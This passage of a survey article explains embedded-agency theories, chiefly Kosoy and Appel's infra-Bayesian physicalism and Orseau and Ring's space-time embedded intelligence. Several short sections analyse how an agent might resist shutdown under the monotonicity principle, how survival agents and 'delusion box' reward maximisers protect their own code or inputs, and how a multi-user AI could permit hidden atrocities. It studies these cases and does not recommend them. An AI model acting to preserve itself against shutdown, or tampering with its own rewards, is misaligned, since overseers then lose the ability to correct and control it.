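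The note is an awkward case for self-location, because the agent is supposed to count "red" among its observations even in a universe with no robot and no red room, only a correct note about what G would do. Kosoy and Appel accept something close to this when they write that an agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulations. They also prove that the test gives the expected answer in ordinary environments. When a Cartesian environment is translated into a physicalist hypothesis, G runs on exactly the histories that occur, and every policy has the same expected loss as before. This equivalence fails when the environment contains a predictor that simulates the agent in a situation that never arises, because a selfish agent may then incur the loss for that situation.

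Next, suppose the robot's chip runs H, an optimised version of G that a compiler has rewritten. H gives the same output as G for every input, but R lists them as separate programs. When the left hand goes up, the physical record settles that H(red) is "left". What it settles about G depends on Θ:

| What the agent believes about G and H | Possible pairs (G(red), H(red)) once the left hand is up | Is G(red) instantiated? |
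|---|---|---|
| Their outputs might differ | (left, left), (right, left) | Not necessarily |
| Their outputs are always equal | (left, left) | Yes |

An agent that hasn't proved the two programs equivalent may fail to recognise itself in its own hardware. When it finds the proof, it learns that it was there all along. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, so no designer can eliminate this problem entirely. Relying on such proofs also leads the agent to count a very wide range of programs as itself. If H were a table listing the right action for every possible history, the agent would find itself there too, a result that Chalmers finds troubling in a theory of mind. If H agreed with G in red rooms but not in green ones, and the agent knew this, it would find itself only in the red rooms.

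The same reasoning applies when somebody alters an agent's code. Suppose the technician replaces G overnight with a program G*. From the next morning, the robot's movements depend on G*, so the universe no longer runs G on histories that include that morning. Kosoy told Filan that modification can be viewed as a special case of destruction. A small repair needn't destroy much, though. If G* differs from G only when the battery is low, and the agent knows this, the universe still runs G on every history where the battery isn't low. G* also has access to its own source code, so it will look for G* rather than G. It will find itself in yesterday's robot only on histories where it can tell that the two programs agree.

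### Quantum physics

The examples so far have given each possible state of the world a probability, but quantum mechanics doesn't provide these probabilities. The Born rule gives the probability of each result for a single observable (any quantity that one could measure), but the theory has no joint distribution for observables that one can't measure together. In Kosoy's construction, a physical state consists of a value for every observable. Each observable follows the Born rule, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the correlations. If two observables each come out "up" half the time, the probability that both are "up" can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

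Kosoy told Filan that this should reproduce the usual predictions of quantum mechanics with a single universe and ordinary randomness. The later article on quantum mechanics compared it with the Copenhagen interpretation, in which a measurement collapses the quantum state to fit the result. The agreement turned out not to be exact, and the claim that only one copy of the agent exists turned out to be false.

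The article's counterexamples use a single quantum bit, and a simplified version shows what goes wrong. A fair quantum coin decides whether the robot sees red or green. It always raises its left hand on green, and G(red) is unknown. On the Copenhagen interpretation, the robot has a 0.5 chance of never seeing red. Reading its memory gives the same number, because the records for the two possible values of G(red) coincide only in the green half. But the robot and coin together are in a quantum state, and the states for "left" and "right" have an inner product of 1/2. The measurement that best tells them apart leaves an overlap of only

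1 − √(1 − 1/4) ≈ 0.13.

The construction includes that observable along with all the others, so G(red) has at most a 0.13 probability of being unrealized.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* does prove a looser kind of agreement. The highest probability that no copy of the agent makes an observation is close to 1 if the Born rule makes that observation very unlikely, and close to 0 if the rule makes it very likely. The article also shows that the lowest average loss an agent can achieve is the same in the long run as under the Copenhagen interpretation, provided that the agent can always get from any situation to any other. This agreement about losses can fail if a first observation has irreversible consequences.

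These results concern the probability that a copy is missing. The highest probability that a copy is present is always 1, because a finer description of the world might reveal a copy. Kosoy gets predictions from the open correlations by relying on the monotonicity principle, under which running fewer programs is never better for the agent. The worst case is then a universe that runs as few programs as the Born rule allows. In a later review under the article, Kosoy cautioned that the results still need rechecking for the non-monotonic version of the theory.

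The article also works through a thought experiment by Eugene Wigner in which two observers are supposed to disagree. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend believes the first measurement collapsed the state, the friend gives each of Wigner's two possible results a probability of 1/2. Wigner, who treats the laboratory as an ordinary quantum system, is certain which result he will get. In the physicalist version, both reason from the same hypothesis, and both are certain of Wigner's result. Kosoy expects such consistency to hold for all agents but hasn't fully formalized the claim.

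The model divides the universe into agent and environment from the start, and the agent's policy appears directly in the equation for how the state changes over time. The model thus assumes that physics depends on G, whereas a physicalist agent would have to discover that dependence. It therefore doesn't test whether an agent could find its own code in a realistic quantum universe.

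## Copies, false memories and death in infra-Bayesian physicalism

With the bridge transform, a physicalist agent can work out on which histories each hypothesis has the universe running its program, G. It still has to decide what G should do on those histories. The agent compares policies, each of which assigns an action to every history. For a policy π, it considers only the pairs (y, α) that are consistent with G following π, a set called C^π. The loss of π is then the worst that its beliefs allow within that set:

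loss of π = max over ω of Σ ω(y, α) · L(y, α).

Here ω ranges over the contributions in the transformed prior that put all their weight on C^π. The agent adopts the policy with the lowest loss.

The loss L depends on what programs output (y) and on which of those facts the physical state settles (α). Kosoy and Appel decided against a loss that depends directly on the physical state. Every hypothesis has its own Φ, so such a loss would need another bridge rule to translate each Φ into the things the agent cares about. Kosoy told Filan that their choice commits the agent to caring equally about a thing and a simulation of it. The agent can't prefer a quantum universe that simulates a classical one to a classical universe that simulates a quantum one, if the same programs run in both.

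### Which runs the agent answers for

The simplest definition of C^π, which Kosoy and Appel call naive, includes a pair only if G's output matches π on every possible history. This definition is close to Dai's updateless decision theory, and it makes the agent responsible for everything that any run of G does, including runs that start from false memories.

Suppose the robot first raises a hand, then sees a red or a green room, then raises a hand again. G always raises the left hand first. A technician loads a fresh chip with the memory "I raised my right hand, then saw red" and runs G on it. Under the naive definition, the agent's policy must cover this history too, and whatever the chip does next is a consequence of the policy.

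Kosoy and Appel replace this with a "fair" definition, which requires G to match π only on histories that pass two tests:

1. At every earlier point in the history, α settles that G, given the history up to that point, takes the action that the history records.
2. The history is consistent with the agent's own computer having returned correct results.

The technician's history fails the first test, because G starts by raising the left hand and the memory is of raising the right. The agent therefore treats G's output on that history as an external fact it isn't responsible for, and assumes the worst output its beliefs allow. A memory can also fail even if G would have taken every action in it. For example, if the chip starts with the memory of a long day and nobody ever ran G on the morning's history, α doesn't determine what G outputs for the morning.

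The reason for the change is that an agent can't learn from experience unless it can trust its memory. Suppose one of two levers is dangerous. The agent presses a test button, a lamp shows which lever to avoid, and after a pause the agent pulls a lever. Pulling the dangerous one gives a loss of 0.6. At the end of the pause, someone also starts a second chip with a memory of the wrong lamp, and if that chip picks the dangerous lever, the loss is 0.4.

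Under the naive definition, an agent that trusts the lamp loses 0.4, because the second chip trusts a false memory of the lamp. An agent that knew the dangerous lever from the start could avoid it whatever it remembered, and lose nothing. The first agent's regret, which is the extra loss from having to learn which lever is dangerous, therefore stays at 0.4 however reliable the lamp is. Under the fair definition, neither agent controls the second chip, so both must assume they will lose 0.4 to it, and the regret is zero.

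The second chip may still pull the dangerous lever. The fair definition makes learning possible partly by having the agent disregard some of its real influence.

The definition requires logical rather than physical continuity. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that goes to sleep and continues its sequence of actions and observations from the same point when it wakes up, so for the agent, nothing has interrupted the history. By the same standard, a simulation counts as real experience if somebody runs G through it step by step, even if every room in it is fictional. The tests also don't check the most recent observation. If the technician lets G raise its left hand and then feeds it a false picture of a red room, "left, red" passes, and the agent is responsible for what it does next.

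Kosoy and Appel describe the fair definition as tentative. Their only supporting result is that C^π doesn't depend on what π prescribes for histories that π would never produce. That is a reasonable requirement, but many other definitions might also satisfy it.

### Why identical copies don't count

UDASSA gives a theory with eight identical robots eight times the weight of a theory with one. Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't represent the number of copies, so a physicalist agent gives the theory with eight no extra weight. If one robot runs G on "red" and its hand depends on the result, α contains only computational universes that agree about G(red). Adding seven robots that do the same thing would leave α unchanged, because they would settle the same fact.

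Kosoy defended this to Filan with an argument about hardware. Two servers that run the same AI in separate rooms seem to be two copies, and presumably they still are if somebody moves them into the same room. But a single computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors from cosmic rays, performs the same duplicate operations. And if duplicate circuits make two copies, it is hard to see why wires of twice the thickness shouldn't. Kosoy sees no general way to draw the line and concludes that there is no such thing as the number of copies.

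A defender of counting could reply that many useful quantities have vague boundaries, such as the number of clouds in the sky. The argument shows that a count would need a convention, and that it would be odd for an agent's beliefs or values to depend on one. It doesn't show that two clearly separate servers count as one, and it gives no reason to abandon the view that a second, identical life has value of its own.

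Copies that see different things do matter. If the universe runs G on both "red" and "green", it settles two facts, and the agent can expect to see each colour in a different branch. Identical copies can also matter indirectly, as parts of a larger computation. If two copies play a game against each other, the universe runs a program that it wouldn't run with only one copy.

In Dai's game with the ten-sided die, the agent guesses that the die didn't land on 0, as Dai recommended. The 90 extra copies run the same program on the same history, so they add no weight to the one outcome in ten where they exist.

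### Existence as evidence

A physicalist agent ignores how many copies of it exist, but it can still treat its existence as evidence when it chooses a policy. If a hypothesis implies that G never runs, every policy has the same loss under that hypothesis, so the hypothesis does not affect how the agent compares policies. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the agent as optimising mainly for the hypotheses under which its source code makes a difference.

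Take the two theories from the discussion of AIXI. Theory A has factories building robots in nearly every possible history, and theory B has a robot in one history in a million. Give them equal prior probability. If A is true, raising the left hand saves the robot 0.5 units of loss wherever it exists, and if B is true, raising the right hand does. Raising the left hand therefore lowers the expected loss by about

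0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25

on account of A, and gives up

0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 0.00000025

on account of B. The robot acts as if A were a million times more likely than B, although it never revised the prior.

AIXI could draw only a weak conclusion in this case, because a short extra instruction let theory B redraw its histories until a robot appeared. A physicalist hypothesis can also contain such an instruction, but it must first describe the target by either the robot's body or G's source code. By the reasoning that applied to the towel, that might take 1,000 bits instead of 10. A's advantage could then be as large as about 2^1,000, instead of about 1,000.

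A hypothesis may also describe a universe so large and varied that G runs on every possible sequence of observations. Whatever the policy, some copy then has the best experiences and another has the worst. Kosoy and Appel note that such hypotheses therefore usually have little influence on the agent's decisions. The exceptions arise with contrived loss functions, such as one that depends on the agent's actions but not on its observations.

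### The loss of a selfish agent

A selfish agent, in Kosoy and Appel's sense, cares only about its own history. A Cartesian agent of this kind has a loss L(d) for each destiny d, a complete sequence of actions and observations up to the time horizon. In a physicalist universe, G may run on several histories or stop before the horizon, so the agent needs a loss for those cases too.

Let h be a history that passes the tests for a real memory, and let a be an action. If α settles that G(h) = a, the extended history ha is an experienced history. With X for the set of all experienced histories, the loss is

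L_phys(y, α) = min over ha in X of ( max over d that begin with ha of L(d) ).

For each experienced history, the inner maximum takes the highest loss among the ways it could have continued. The outer minimum then picks the history for which this loss is lowest. If there is one copy and it lives until the horizon, only one destiny fits its full history, and the formula returns the ordinary Cartesian loss.

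In the coloured-room example, suppose a day with a red room has a loss of 0.2 and a day with a green room has a loss of 0.9, whichever hands the robot raises. Assume the robot has raised its first hand.

| What the universe runs after the first action | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| G in a red room only | red costs 0.2 | 0.2 |
| G in a green room only | green costs 0.9 | 0.9 |
| G in both rooms | the smaller of 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.2 |
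| Nothing, because the robot has stopped | the worse of 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.9 |

An experience counts only once the universe has determined G's response to it. If the crusher destroys the robot after the red picture reaches the chip but before the chip has selected a hand, the last experienced history is still the first action, and the loss is 0.9. If nobody switches the robot on, X is empty and the formula has nothing to minimise over. The natural convention is then to use the worst loss of any destiny, which is also 0.9.

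The robot that stops is as badly off as the robot in the green room only because green is the worst thing that can happen. If black rooms were also possible and had a loss of 1, stopping early would have a loss of 1 too, and the robot would prefer a guaranteed green room to the crusher. The loss assigned to death therefore depends on the worst experience that the designer thought to include. In AIXI, death has a fixed value of 0, and its attractiveness depends on the range of the other rewards.

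The last two columns of such a table also show why a robot in a green room might be tempted to use a spare computer to run G on "left, red". The robot really did raise its left hand first, so this history passes the tests, and the robot's loss falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Only the best-off copy matters, so the selfish agent then no longer cares what happens in the green room.

### The monotonicity principle

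Kosoy and Appel call the formula somewhat arbitrary. They could have combined the experienced histories in other ways. But every loss function in their theory has to obey one constraint, the monotonicity principle: running more computations can never increase the agent's loss. For the two rooms, this means

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both), and

L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

The constraint arises because an agent using the bridge transform can never be certain that a program isn't running. Kosoy gave Filan the example that something smaller than quantum fields might encode suffering people. The agent can't rule this out, however much physics it knows.

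Suppose an agent wants G(red) not to run, so it assigns a loss of 1 if G(red) runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent judges each policy by its worst case, and in the worst case G(red) is running in some hidden process. Every policy therefore has a loss of 1, and the preference has no effect on what the agent does.

Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this. For any loss function L, define

L_max(y, α) = max of L(y, α′) over all α′ contained in α that still contain y.

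A smaller set α′ settles more facts, so L_max is the worst loss that could result if more programs were running than α requires. The transformed belief assigns L and L_max the same value. If a designer tried to make death less bad by assigning "neither" a loss of 0.5, the agent would still act as though death had a loss of 0.9, because "green only" settles more facts and has a loss of 0.9.

It follows that death is never better than any life the agent could have had. An additional copy of a selfish agent can't make things worse for it, even if the copy is always in the worst room available. For an agent with unselfish goals, destroying everything it cares about is never better than any world that could have existed, and creating another, disconnected world never makes things worse. People seem to disagree, since they can describe lives and worlds that they think are worse than nonexistence.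 The principle is also a problem for anyone who wants a selfish agent to accept being shut down.

### What Kosoy and Appel made of it

The 2021 article lists four possible responses, roughly from the most plausible to the least.

Perhaps perfect physicalists do obey the principle, and human beings aren't perfect physicalists. There was no evolutionary pressure to make them so, and people took many centuries to stop regarding their minds as metaphysically special. A theory of human values would then need to describe Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, perhaps with an added rule for which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. Kosoy later sketched something like this and called the agents "transcartesian". Each hypothesis includes a map from the physical state to the history of one privileged person, the user, and the AI's loss depends on that history without any monotonicity constraint.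 The map is a bridge rule, so each hypothesis again needs extra bits to specify it.

The formalism may also be wrong. Kosoy and Appel mention an easy fix, which is to keep only the contributions that assume as few running programs as possible. They rejected it because it conflicts with the refinement properties of the bridge transform, and they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

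The third response is that nobody can be certain of what follows death, because each death is the agent's first. Suppose black rooms cost 1, and the robot thinks there is one chance in four that the crusher will somehow deliver it to a red room. The crusher then has an expected loss of

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8,

which is less than the 0.9 of a certain green room. An agent that seems to prefer death might really have a prior that favours an afterlife. This works as a reinterpretation of behaviour, but it doesn't help a person who is convinced that death is the end and would still choose it over torture.

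The last option is to accept the principle and its consequences. Kosoy and Appel argue that this might be less harmful in practice than it sounds. They imagine an AI that has learned a user's goals and pursues them in monotonic form. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but if only those options remain, something has already gone badly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, because the terrible ones wouldn't count against it. Usually it would gain nothing by this, but an AI that had to satisfy several users might. It could make one world for Alice and another for Bob, and ignore the atrocities against Bob in Alice's world. Kosoy and Appel add that they could easily have missed other ways for such an AI to fail.

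None of the four satisfied Kosoy. A year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every known solution meant accepting something philosophically strange.

### The conservative bridge transform

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published a repair in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, crediting Kosoy with the mathematics. It resembles the cheap way out that the 2021 article had rejected. Ogren renames the original operation the liberal bridge transform and builds the conservative one from it in four steps:

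1. Compute the liberal bridge transform.
2. Keep only its maximal contributions, meaning those in which no α could be any larger. These leave as many facts about programs unsettled as the hypothesis allows.
3. Add every contribution that results from replacing each y with some s(y) and deleting the weight of any triple in which s(y) is not in α.
4. Fill in the weighted averages, the limits and the smaller contributions, so that the result is again a belief of the required kind.

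According to Kosoy, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. For the robot that nobody ever switches on, the liberal transform contains both α = {left} and α = {left, right}. Only the second is maximal, so the agent can now be certain that G(red) isn't running. For the factory that fails to switch on 30% of its robots, the probability that G(red) is unrealized was previously at most 0.3 and is now exactly 0.3.

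This allows the agent a wider range of preferences. A selfish agent can assign death a loss of 0.5, between the losses for a red room and a green one, and will act on that preference. It can also care about more than its best-off copy. If both rooms occur, its loss could be the average of 0.2 and 0.9, which is 0.55, or the worse of the two, 0.9. Extra identical copies still make no difference, because α is still only a set of computational universes.

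The transform also gives the theory a cleaner notion of a hypothesis. Ogren defines a computationalist hypothesis as a belief about pairs (y, α), with no physical states, that meets two conditions. The correct computational universe must be in α, and if α leaves several computational universes open, the belief must allow any of them to be the correct one. The conservative transform can produce every belief of this kind, and it leaves each of them unchanged. The liberal transform can't produce the ones that rule out a running program.

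The conditions imply that a program must run if its result determines whether another program runs. For example, if the factory switches the robot on only when a certain long number is prime, and everything else that affects whether G runs is settled, the universe must also run the program that tests whether the number is prime.

Under the liberal transform, narrowing a hypothesis can only narrow the conclusions about which programs run. The conservative transform lacks this refinement property. Ogren gives a counterexample with one physical state and two computational universes, which we can read as the robot without power. While the agent is completely uncertain about G(red), it concludes that G(red) isn't running. When it works out that G(red) is "left", α can only be {left}, and it concludes that G(red) is running, even though the physical record is still "never switched on".

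Suppose this agent assigns a loss of 1 if G(red) runs and 0 otherwise. It expects a loss of 0 before the proof and 1 afterwards. Under the liberal transform, it would have expected a loss of 1 both times, and in general learning could never raise the expected loss. An agent with the conservative transform can therefore have a motive to avoid doing mathematics.

Ogren wants this in some cases. If an AI predicts a person's suffering in enough detail, it may create that suffering in its own memory, a danger known as mindcrime. A physicalist agent that cares about this would use rough heuristics instead of a full simulation. But according to a footnote, fear of mindcrime may get in the way of learning, and the agent might have to disregard whatever happens on one trusted computer.

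A more detailed description of the world can also overturn a conclusion. If a hypothesis describes only the outside of a sealed box, which looks the same whatever G(red) is, the conservative agent is certain that G(red) isn't running in it. Under a more detailed hypothesis that includes a working chip inside the box, G(red) is running. The liberal agent would have kept that possibility open from the start.

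Ogren considers the monotonicity problem resolved. Kosoy is more cautious and thinks the principle still expresses something true about learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. The repair lets an agent assume that hidden computations are absent, and care about their absence, but gives it no way to check.

### What physicalist agents can learn

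The 2021 article proves no regret bounds, which are guarantees that an agent's regret stays below some limit. Such a bound would be the natural test of whether the fair definition works. Kosoy described to Filan the simplest bounds one could expect. If the agent can perform an experiment that reveals which universe it is in and adds almost nothing to its loss, its loss should be about the same as if it had known from the start. The same should hold for a computation it can run without adding to its loss, such as a test of whether a number is prime.

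The article does define a score for an agent's source code. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline distribution does at least as well as the agent's own. With logarithms to base 2, an agent scores 10 if only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well. No agent can have an infinite score, so there is no obvious physicalist counterpart of AIXI. Kosoy and Appel expect that a program could reach any finite score by obtaining its own source code and searching through policies by brute force, but they left the proof for later.

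Kosoy has since sketched what learning should mean for such an agent. In general, it can't learn the physical world by trial and error, because a single irreversible mistake may end the trial. It can safely learn mathematics, if one ignores the side effects of computing. Kosoy therefore splits the agent into a simulator, a learner and a controller. The learner first runs computational experiments on the simulator, with no contact with the outside world, and then writes a program for the controller, which acts. The learner's average regret should approach zero as the time for computing grows. Kosoy's sketch defines success this way but doesn't prove that any algorithm achieves it.

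In 2025, Ogren still listed two tasks as future work: defining a form of regret that physicalist agents can keep low, and proving bounds on it. No such bounds appear to have been published since. The papers Kosoy announced in April and June of that year, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* and *Ambiguous Online Learning*, don't mention physicalism in their titles. Kosoy has also renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, to be closer to the terminology of academic philosophy. Kosoy says one can even see the theory as a rejection of physicalism, since it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about computable mathematics.

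## Space-time embedded intelligence: the environment computes the agent

A physicalist agent has to find its own program in the universe. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, 2012), published nine years before Kosoy and Appel's article, proposes a theory that leaves this task to the programmers, who write the agent's first program. The universe determines everything that follows, and an equation scores the result.

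Orseau and Ring started from two earlier standards of intelligence. Shane Legg's standard ranks agents by their total reward across a vast class of environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI ranks first, but a real machine built to match it would compute forever and never act. Stuart Russell's standard, bounded optimality, picks the best program that a particular computer can run in the time available. Both standards keep the agent's computation separate from the environment. Orseau and Ring moved that computation into the environment in two steps.

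### The environment can rewrite the agent

In the first step, the agent's code and memory are in the environment, but an outside device still runs the code, instantly and without limit. At each time step, the current program π_t proposes a successor, π′. The environment takes in the proposal and produces the program that the agent will actually have next, π_{t+1}. If h is everything that happened before step t, the value of the current program is

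V(π_t, h) = Σ_{π′} π_t(π′) Σ_{π_{t+1}} ρ(π_{t+1} | h π_t π′) · [γ_t u + V(π_{t+1}, h π_t π′)].

Here π_t(π′) is the probability that the program proposes π′, and ρ gives the probability of each thing the environment might do with the proposal. The utility u scores the history so far with a number between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the weight of step t.

The formula has no separate terms for actions or observations. The environment can read a motor command out of π′ and write a camera frame into π_{t+1}, so the shared memory replaces both channels.

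Suppose the robot's program G proposes to keep running G, but the technician installs G* overnight. Unlike AIXI's plans, this formula accounts for the replacement, because tomorrow's value is that of whatever program the environment has installed. Orseau and Ring point out that such an agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code, and that AIXI can't.

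The agent can also die. A year earlier, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau had defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They compared it with a reward-maximising agent that can alter its own inputs through a "delusion box". The reward-maximiser can give itself the maximum reward at every step, so it only needs to preserve the code that does so. They argue that in the simple case where the code can change only into a "simpleton" program that sets every input to 0, the best reward-maximiser behaves exactly like the best survival agent.

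An agent whose memory is part of the environment can't fully trust it. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), show that an agent can prove a memory false if it contains an action that the agent's program would never have taken. Kosoy and Appel's first test for a real memory works the same way. But an environment can let the agent run for 100 steps, delete the last 50 from its memory, and change the last remaining observation. The agent can't detect the change because the shortened memory still fits its program, and the environment can do this repeatedly.

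They also prove that an agent with an unreliable memory may need to act at random. Suppose an environment records which hand a robot raises at the second step. From then on, it rewards the robot only for raising the other hand, and otherwise restores the memory the robot had at the second step. A deterministic robot always does the same thing with the same memory, so it never gets a reward, while a robot that tosses a coin gets one about half the time.

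### No program is best in every environment

In the ordinary agent-environment loop, an environment responds only to actions, so two programs that always act alike earn the same rewards. An environment that contains the agent's code can reward them differently. For any program π, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that gives a reward of 0 at every step if the agent is π and 1 otherwise. Since every program has such an environment, no reinforcement-learning agent can match the long-run performance of every other agent in all environments.

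Such an environment could reward H, the optimised version of G, and give G nothing, even though the two programs have identical outputs. So no ranking of programs holds in every universe, and the choice of program has to depend on which environments are likely. A simplicity prior would make these environments unlikely unless π is very short, because an environment must contain a description of π to single it out. The same reasoning protected the physicalist agent from the towel hypothesis.

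### The environment runs the code

In the second step, Orseau and Ring remove the outside device. The environment now runs the agent's program as part of its own computation. The factor π_t(π′) disappears into ρ, because the program's proposal is one more thing that the environment computes. The final definition is

π* = arg max over π₁ in Π^l of V(π₁), where

V(π_{<t}) = Σ_{π_t ∈ Π} ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) · [γ_t u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t})].

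The symbols have these meanings:

- Π is the set of possible agents, and Π^l contains those whose description takes at most l bits.
- π_t is the agent's complete state at step t, including its memory. π_{<t} is the sequence of states before step t, and π_{1:t} also includes step t.
- ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) is the probability that the environment turns the agent into π_t after that sequence.
- u(π_{1:t}) is the utility of the sequence so far, between 0 and 1.
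- γ_t is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1 over all steps.
- V is the expected total of the weighted utilities still to come.
- π* is the best program to start with.

The length limit l applies only to the first program. From the second step on, the agent can grow as large as its environment allows. Without the limit, the best first program might be infinitely long, because nothing is yet known about the environment. The limit leaves fewer than 2^(l+1) candidates, so at least one has the highest value. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write.

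The definition needs no time limit because the environment determines how much computing the agent does. It also covers side effects of computing that the ordinary loop leaves out. In Soares's game with the box of prizes, an accurate ρ would include the heat from reversing the hash, so a program that overheated would score badly without a special rule about thermometers. An agent could also gain by improving its own hardware.

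### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The designers fill a square of √l by √l cells with any pattern, which is the agent's first program. If l is 10,000, the square is 100 cells wide and has 2^10,000 possible patterns. The cells outside the square can start in any state.

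Part of the agent's pattern is its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step when the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart.

Suppose only the three steps after the start count, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a destroyed heart never grows back. If a program's heart survives each step with probability 0.9, the program scores

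0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.25 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.835.

If the probability is 0.5, the score is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5² + 0.25 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.344.

The designers should choose the first program. The Game of Life is deterministic, so these probabilities express the designers' uncertainty about the cells outside the square.

The weights can change the ranking. Suppose a third program spends the first step building a shield. Its heart survives that step with probability 0.7 and is safe from then on, so the program scores 0.7 and ranks below the first. If ten steps counted equally, it would still score 0.7, while the first program's score would fall to about 0.586.

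The winning pattern doesn't have to represent the utility function or the weights. Orseau and Ring expect that, if l is large enough, the best program may have to learn about its surroundings and respond intelligently. But the Game of Life has small patterns, called eaters, that absorb gliders and then repair themselves. If a ring of eaters protects the heart better than anything else, the ring is π*, although few people would call it intelligent.

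### Who has to find the agent

A program can win this contest without working out where it is. The designers chose the square and defined the utility function that detects the heart, and they rank the candidate programs from outside. A program that models itself ranks higher only if doing so raises its score.

The designers still have to locate the agent. Their ρ must specify where in the world the first program goes, and u must identify the heart even after it has drifted from the original square. AIXI gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its reading routine is, but the definition of π* includes no penalty for the length of the corresponding parts of ρ and u.

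Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the boundary between agent and environment may soon blur or disappear. They suggest that after the first few steps π_t can be seen as a window onto whatever part of the environment the utility function u uses. This window can cover the whole environment, so u could, for instance, count every live cell on the grid. The designers can therefore set goals about things the agent never observes, such as the welfare of a person in a building it will never enter. They would first have to define a person in terms of the states of the world, which is the difficulty Soares raised with diamonds.

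The article leaves open the question "Who is the agent?" and mentions π₁, u and γ as things that might define the agent's identity. The answer affects the score. Suppose a program copies itself, including its heart, to a distant part of the grid, and a glider then destroys the original. The agent has survived if u depends on whether the heart exists anywhere on the grid, but not if u depends only on the original. The equation can be used with either definition of u.

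It is also unclear who chooses. According to Orseau and Ring, only the programmers who define the first program genuinely choose, because the environment computes everything the agent does afterwards. But the programmers are part of the environment too, so their choice follows from its initial conditions. The maximisation in the formula therefore describes a choice made from outside the universe.

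This raises the question of which environments are most likely to have produced a given agent. An ordinary reinforcement learner can't ask it, since the theory assumes that the learner exists from the first step. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* doesn't answer the question, but *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* comes close to an answer for an agent that knows its current memory, m, but not how many steps have passed. For an agent that only observes, the probability of m is

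Σ_q w_q · (1/Γ) · Σ_{t: q produces m at step t} γ_t,

where w_q is the prior weight of environment q and Γ is the sum of all the γ_t. Each environment gets credit for every step at which it produces m.

Suppose the weights of the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Environment A produces m only at step 1, and environment B produces it at steps 2 and 3. If they have equal priors, the agent should favour A by 1/2 to 3/8, or 4 to 3, even though B produces m twice, because earlier steps have larger weights. Orseau and Ring include the weights to make the sum converge, and no evidence supports the preference for early steps. Repeated occurrences add up here, as copies do in UDASSA, whereas a physicalist agent ignores identical copies. The formula also assumes that each environment has a marked output that serves as the agent's memory. The agent can use the formula to infer which environment it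 is probably in, but not which part of that environment it is.

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* supplies the missing part by combining Orseau and Ring's equation with Hutter's locating program. It replaces the sequence of programs with a sequence of "mind-states", each of which encodes a whole brain, and uses a simplicity prior for ρ. Given that its current state is a, an agent should then value the experiences of another mind-state b with a weight of roughly

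2^−K(b | a),

where K(b | a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b from a. If tomorrow's version of you takes 20 bits and a stranger takes 50, tomorrow's version gets about a billion times as much weight. The derivation relies on approximations whose accuracy it leaves to future research. It shows that the original equation can be joined to a theory of self-location, but the locating rule has to come from elsewhere.

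### How much the equation leaves to ρ

Soares objects that ρ must already describe the designers' beliefs about the environment, so the proposal explains little about how an agent could learn about a world that contains it. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls the framework elegant and praises it for making so few assumptions that it can express any way of embedding an agent. But he thinks it can't be the basis of a solution, because it includes no way to calculate ρ. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter similarly grant that the theory seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence.

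Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ. They suggest combining a universal prior with whatever relevant knowledge people have. The designers would have to rely mostly on that knowledge. A plain simplicity prior favors very simple hypotheses, such as that the first state repeats forever. If that were true, every program with a heart would get the same score, however clever it was. To determine which program is better, the designers need to know the environment's physics, such as how gliders move and what they destroy.

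Later proposals restore some of the missing structure. Hibbard's agent calculates how much value followed each of its past actions and learns a model that predicts this value for its next action. If more memory or a faster processor has led to better results, the model can learn that too. Hibbard argues that this self-modeling isn't circular, because an agent with limited resources learns only an approximate model of itself. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) again treats the environment as a computation that simulates the agent, but it describes what the agent can do in terms of inputs and outputs, which Orseau and Ring had dropped.

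Orseau and Ring have a better case on self-reference. An embedded agent changes its environment just by computing, so when it calculates the consequences of its actions, it has to predict the calculation too. Their equation covers this without a special rule, because it scores each program together with all the effects of running it. A program scores higher if it gains more by modelling itself than it loses through the extra computing, so the best program deals with self-reference exactly as far as doing so raises its score.

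This defines the best program but doesn't help anyone find it. Programmers who tried to calculate V would be inside the universe that ρ describes, so they would have to predict events that include their own calculation, which is the problem the agent no longer has to solve.

### Many boundaries over one world

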